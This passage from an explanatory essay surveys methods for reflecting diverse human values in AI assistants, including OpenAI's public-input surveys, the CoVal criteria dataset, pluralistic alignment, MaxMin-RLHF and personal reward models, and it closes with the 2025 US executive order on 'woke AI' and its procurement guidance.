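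OpenAI then looked for changes that would reduce the disagreement. A reasoning model proposed some, and a researcher who had read the participants' comments proposed others. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want an assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

One change that OpenAI adopted clarified its rule on political persuasion more than it changed the principle. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general" persuasive content, and the new text allows such content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two larger changes that many participants wanted. It rejected political content tailored to particular groups or people because of the risk of mass political targeting, and it said that erotica for consenting adults needed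 more research first.

The influence of such a survey is hard to measure. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults, and after a public backlash Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated later that month still barred erotica in most contexts. It also includes guidance on indirect expressions of suicidal intent and an example of criticising "conversion therapy" as unscientific. Both match what participants wanted, but the document doesn't credit the survey. It says that users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since May 2024, so OpenAI might have changed its mind about erotica without the survey.

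By Coyne's standard, the participants had no authority. Raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions, much as governments do when they set up independent agencies. OpenAI openly kept the final decision for its internal reviewers. It had reason to, since someone ranking answers one at a time isn't thinking about how a million tailored political messages would affect an election. But if a company accepts only the changes it finds acceptable, it is only consulting the participants, and the result still depends on its staff's values.

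### Asking people for their reasons

OpenAI's follow-up in January 2026 drew on more of the same participants' responses. Besides ranking answers, they had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these into a public dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Unlike ordinary preference data, the criteria suggest why people preferred an answer.

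The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria side by side. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it satisfies, giving each one a weight of

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and divide by the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives small groups a lot of influence. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2, or 10. One participant who writes a criterion and rates it 10 gives it the same weight. Anyone who learned the formula could therefore gain by exaggerating.

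A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The criteria are to encourage unconditional love, to keep a neutral tone without expressing personal opinions, to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and to provide conversation starters. The second and third look hard to reconcile. A parent with traditional beliefs would also see the third as rejecting their request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in their sample, and here it made one of those views a requirement.

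They tested the scores on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, using new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. So a few written criteria can predict a group's general preference fairly well but still predict a particular person's preference poorly.

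In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

### Giving different groups their own scores

Each of these projects produces a single set of rules or a single summary of the crowd's views. Other researchers have tried to preserve disagreement during training. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) builds on three definitions that Sorensen and colleagues published in 2024. An assistant has Overton pluralism if a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable.) It has steerable pluralism if it can take on a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a Catholic parent. It has distributional pluralism if its answers over many attempts match the spread of views in a population.

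OpinionQA measures distributional pluralism, which is useful for simulating a survey. But with this approach, parents asking for advice would again get answers picked at random. Overton pluralism is better for an undecided parent, and steerable pluralism is better for one who knows which tradition they want to follow.

The simplest technique is to reweight the raters. Suppose 80% of raters are secular and 20% devout, but the public is 60% secular and 40% devout. Each secular rater's choices then get a weight of 0.75 (0.6/0.8), and each devout rater's choices get a weight of 2 (0.4/0.2). If 75% of secular raters and 20% of devout raters prefer letting the girl decide, weighting lowers the overall share who prefer it from 64% to 53%.

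This takes little extra work, but it makes the results less precise. In this example, 1,000 weighted raters give an average about as precise as 800 unweighted ones would, and the loss grows as the pool becomes less balanced. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no raters, and it still produces a single set of scores. With even starting odds and β at 0.1, training would turn the 53% majority into an assistant that says "let her decide" about 77% of the time. That is much closer to the public than the 99.7% it would reach without weights, but it still overstates the majority.

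A second technique has the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer. In one version of distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed, the model gives each answer an average μ and a variance σ². The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is one point higher and the variances add up to 1, a rater should prefer A 84% of the time. If they add up to 9, because people disagree strongly about these answers, the figure falls to 63%.

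A developer can use the spread to see where a single average is misleading. Suppose 60% of people would score answer A at 2 and the rest at −1, while everyone would score answer B at 0.5. A has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.5, but a cautious developer could choose B because nobody dislikes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this caution to Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, and their better version roughly halved how often the reward model preferred harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. The assistant could also set out several views when the spread is wide, which would be a route to Overton pluralism. The estimates need care, though, because a 63% vote on one pair could reflect either a large lead with a wide spread or a small lead with a narrow one, and the model has to infer which from other comparisons.

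### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group. The method doesn't need to know anyone's religion or politics. It starts with a guess at the groups, fits a reward model to each, moves every rater to the group whose model best explains their choices, and repeats until the groups settle. The assistant then trains to maximise

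(expected reward of the worst-off group) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Suppose that 80% of raters are secular and 20% devout, and their reward models score three answers to the parent as follows:

| | Secular raters | Devout raters | Average over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let her decide | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Come on major holidays | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Come every week | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Maximising the average favours letting the girl decide. If we ignore the KL penalty, MaxMin-RLHF favours the holiday compromise, because that answer gives the less satisfied group 0.6. Giving each of the other two answers half the time would give both groups only 0.5.

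Chakraborty and colleagues reported that their method raised win rates over ordinary RLHF by more than 16% on average, and by over 33% for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. The groups in their study disagreed about things like how simple or expert an answer should be. Religious disagreements may be harder, because there isn't always a compromise both sides can accept.

The method also depends on comparing one group's satisfaction with another's, and preference data don't support that comparison. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score in the devout column would fit the raters' choices equally well. The devout group would then get at least 1.0 from every answer, so the secular group would never be better off, and the method would choose "let her decide". Developers can put the scores on a common scale, but they have to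 choose which one.

The number of groups also has a large effect. Dividing raters into two groups gives the devout raters' preferences fair weight, but dividing them into 50 might create a group of a few people who want the assistant to insult immigrants. If that group were the least satisfied, the method would give its preferences the most weight. A developer would have to decide which groups deserve this protection, which is much the same judgment that Gabriel's approach requires.

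### A reward model for each person

Personal reward models take the division furthest by scoring responses separately for each user. They are the natural way to train a model for steerable pluralism, and they can reflect the large differences found between people in the same demographic group.

The main drawback is that each person has to supply data. Sorensen's "value profiles" reduce how much is needed. One model reads a few of a rater's past judgments and describes in words the values that might explain them. Another uses that description to predict the rater's further judgments. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original examples. Grouping raters by profile also predicted their judgments far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups.

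Users could also read and correct a written profile, but it would give a company a record of their moral and religious views. Better predictions of what a user wants to hear also make flattery easier, so a developer that adopted personal rewards would need another signal for when the assistant should disagree.

Standard post-training works against all of these aims. Sorensen found that current instruction-tuning methods made models worse at adapting to individual judgments, less varied in their answers and less like the populations they were supposed to match. Base models did better on these measures but followed instructions poorly. Sorensen's alternative, Spectrum Tuning, trains on more than 40 datasets in which the right answer varies with the person or the context. It improved both instruction-following and several forms of pluralism, so developers may not have to give up usefulness to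 get more variety.

None of these techniques can recover values that no candidate answer expresses, so datasets with deliberately varied answers, such as Community Alignment, matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

### The federal order on "woke AI"

The US government has instead used its power as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It bars agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas" and names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of them, according to Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to anyone else.

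It sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they should be nonpartisan tools, and developers should not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to put the principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, agencies can also ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political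 bias, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have begun to carry this out. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* introduced a contract clause that also binds subcontractors. The department left out its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run the national laboratories, because it was still working out how to apply the policy to research.

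The neutrality principle has a limited effect on the lean that researchers have measured because it forbids only *intentional* bias, and most of the evidence points to pretraining text, example answers and other sources that need not be intentional. The disclosure exception narrows the principle further, since a developer could keep a contested judgment in its model and tell users about it. A contract officer who wanted to go beyond intentions would have to choose a test for bias, and the conflict between Anthropic's results and the *Washington Post*'s suggests that this choice would largely determine the result.

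The most serious objection is that the order replaces one group's values with another's. It names an agenda associated with the left but no counterpart on the right, and it also criticizes concepts such as critical race theory and unconscious bias. Companies that don't want to maintain a separate model for the government might change the version everyone uses. Elected or appointed US officials would then influence the answers given to people in Lagos and Jakarta, who can't vote in US elections.

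The order's defenders can reasonably reply that a government may decide what it buys, and that the two principles themselves favour neither party. Vought's guidance doesn't mention diversity, equity and inclusion. If applied evenly, the guidance would also exclude a model whose maker had secretly trained it to promote conservative views.

The two principles are hard to apply evenly because they can conflict. Suppose a federal employee asks why Black families have less wealth on average than White families. One official could consider an answer about past discrimination in housing and lending historically accurate, while another could consider it ideological dogma. Vought's guidance lists which documents agencies should collect but includes no standard for deciding between these two views, and a later administration could apply the same wording differently.
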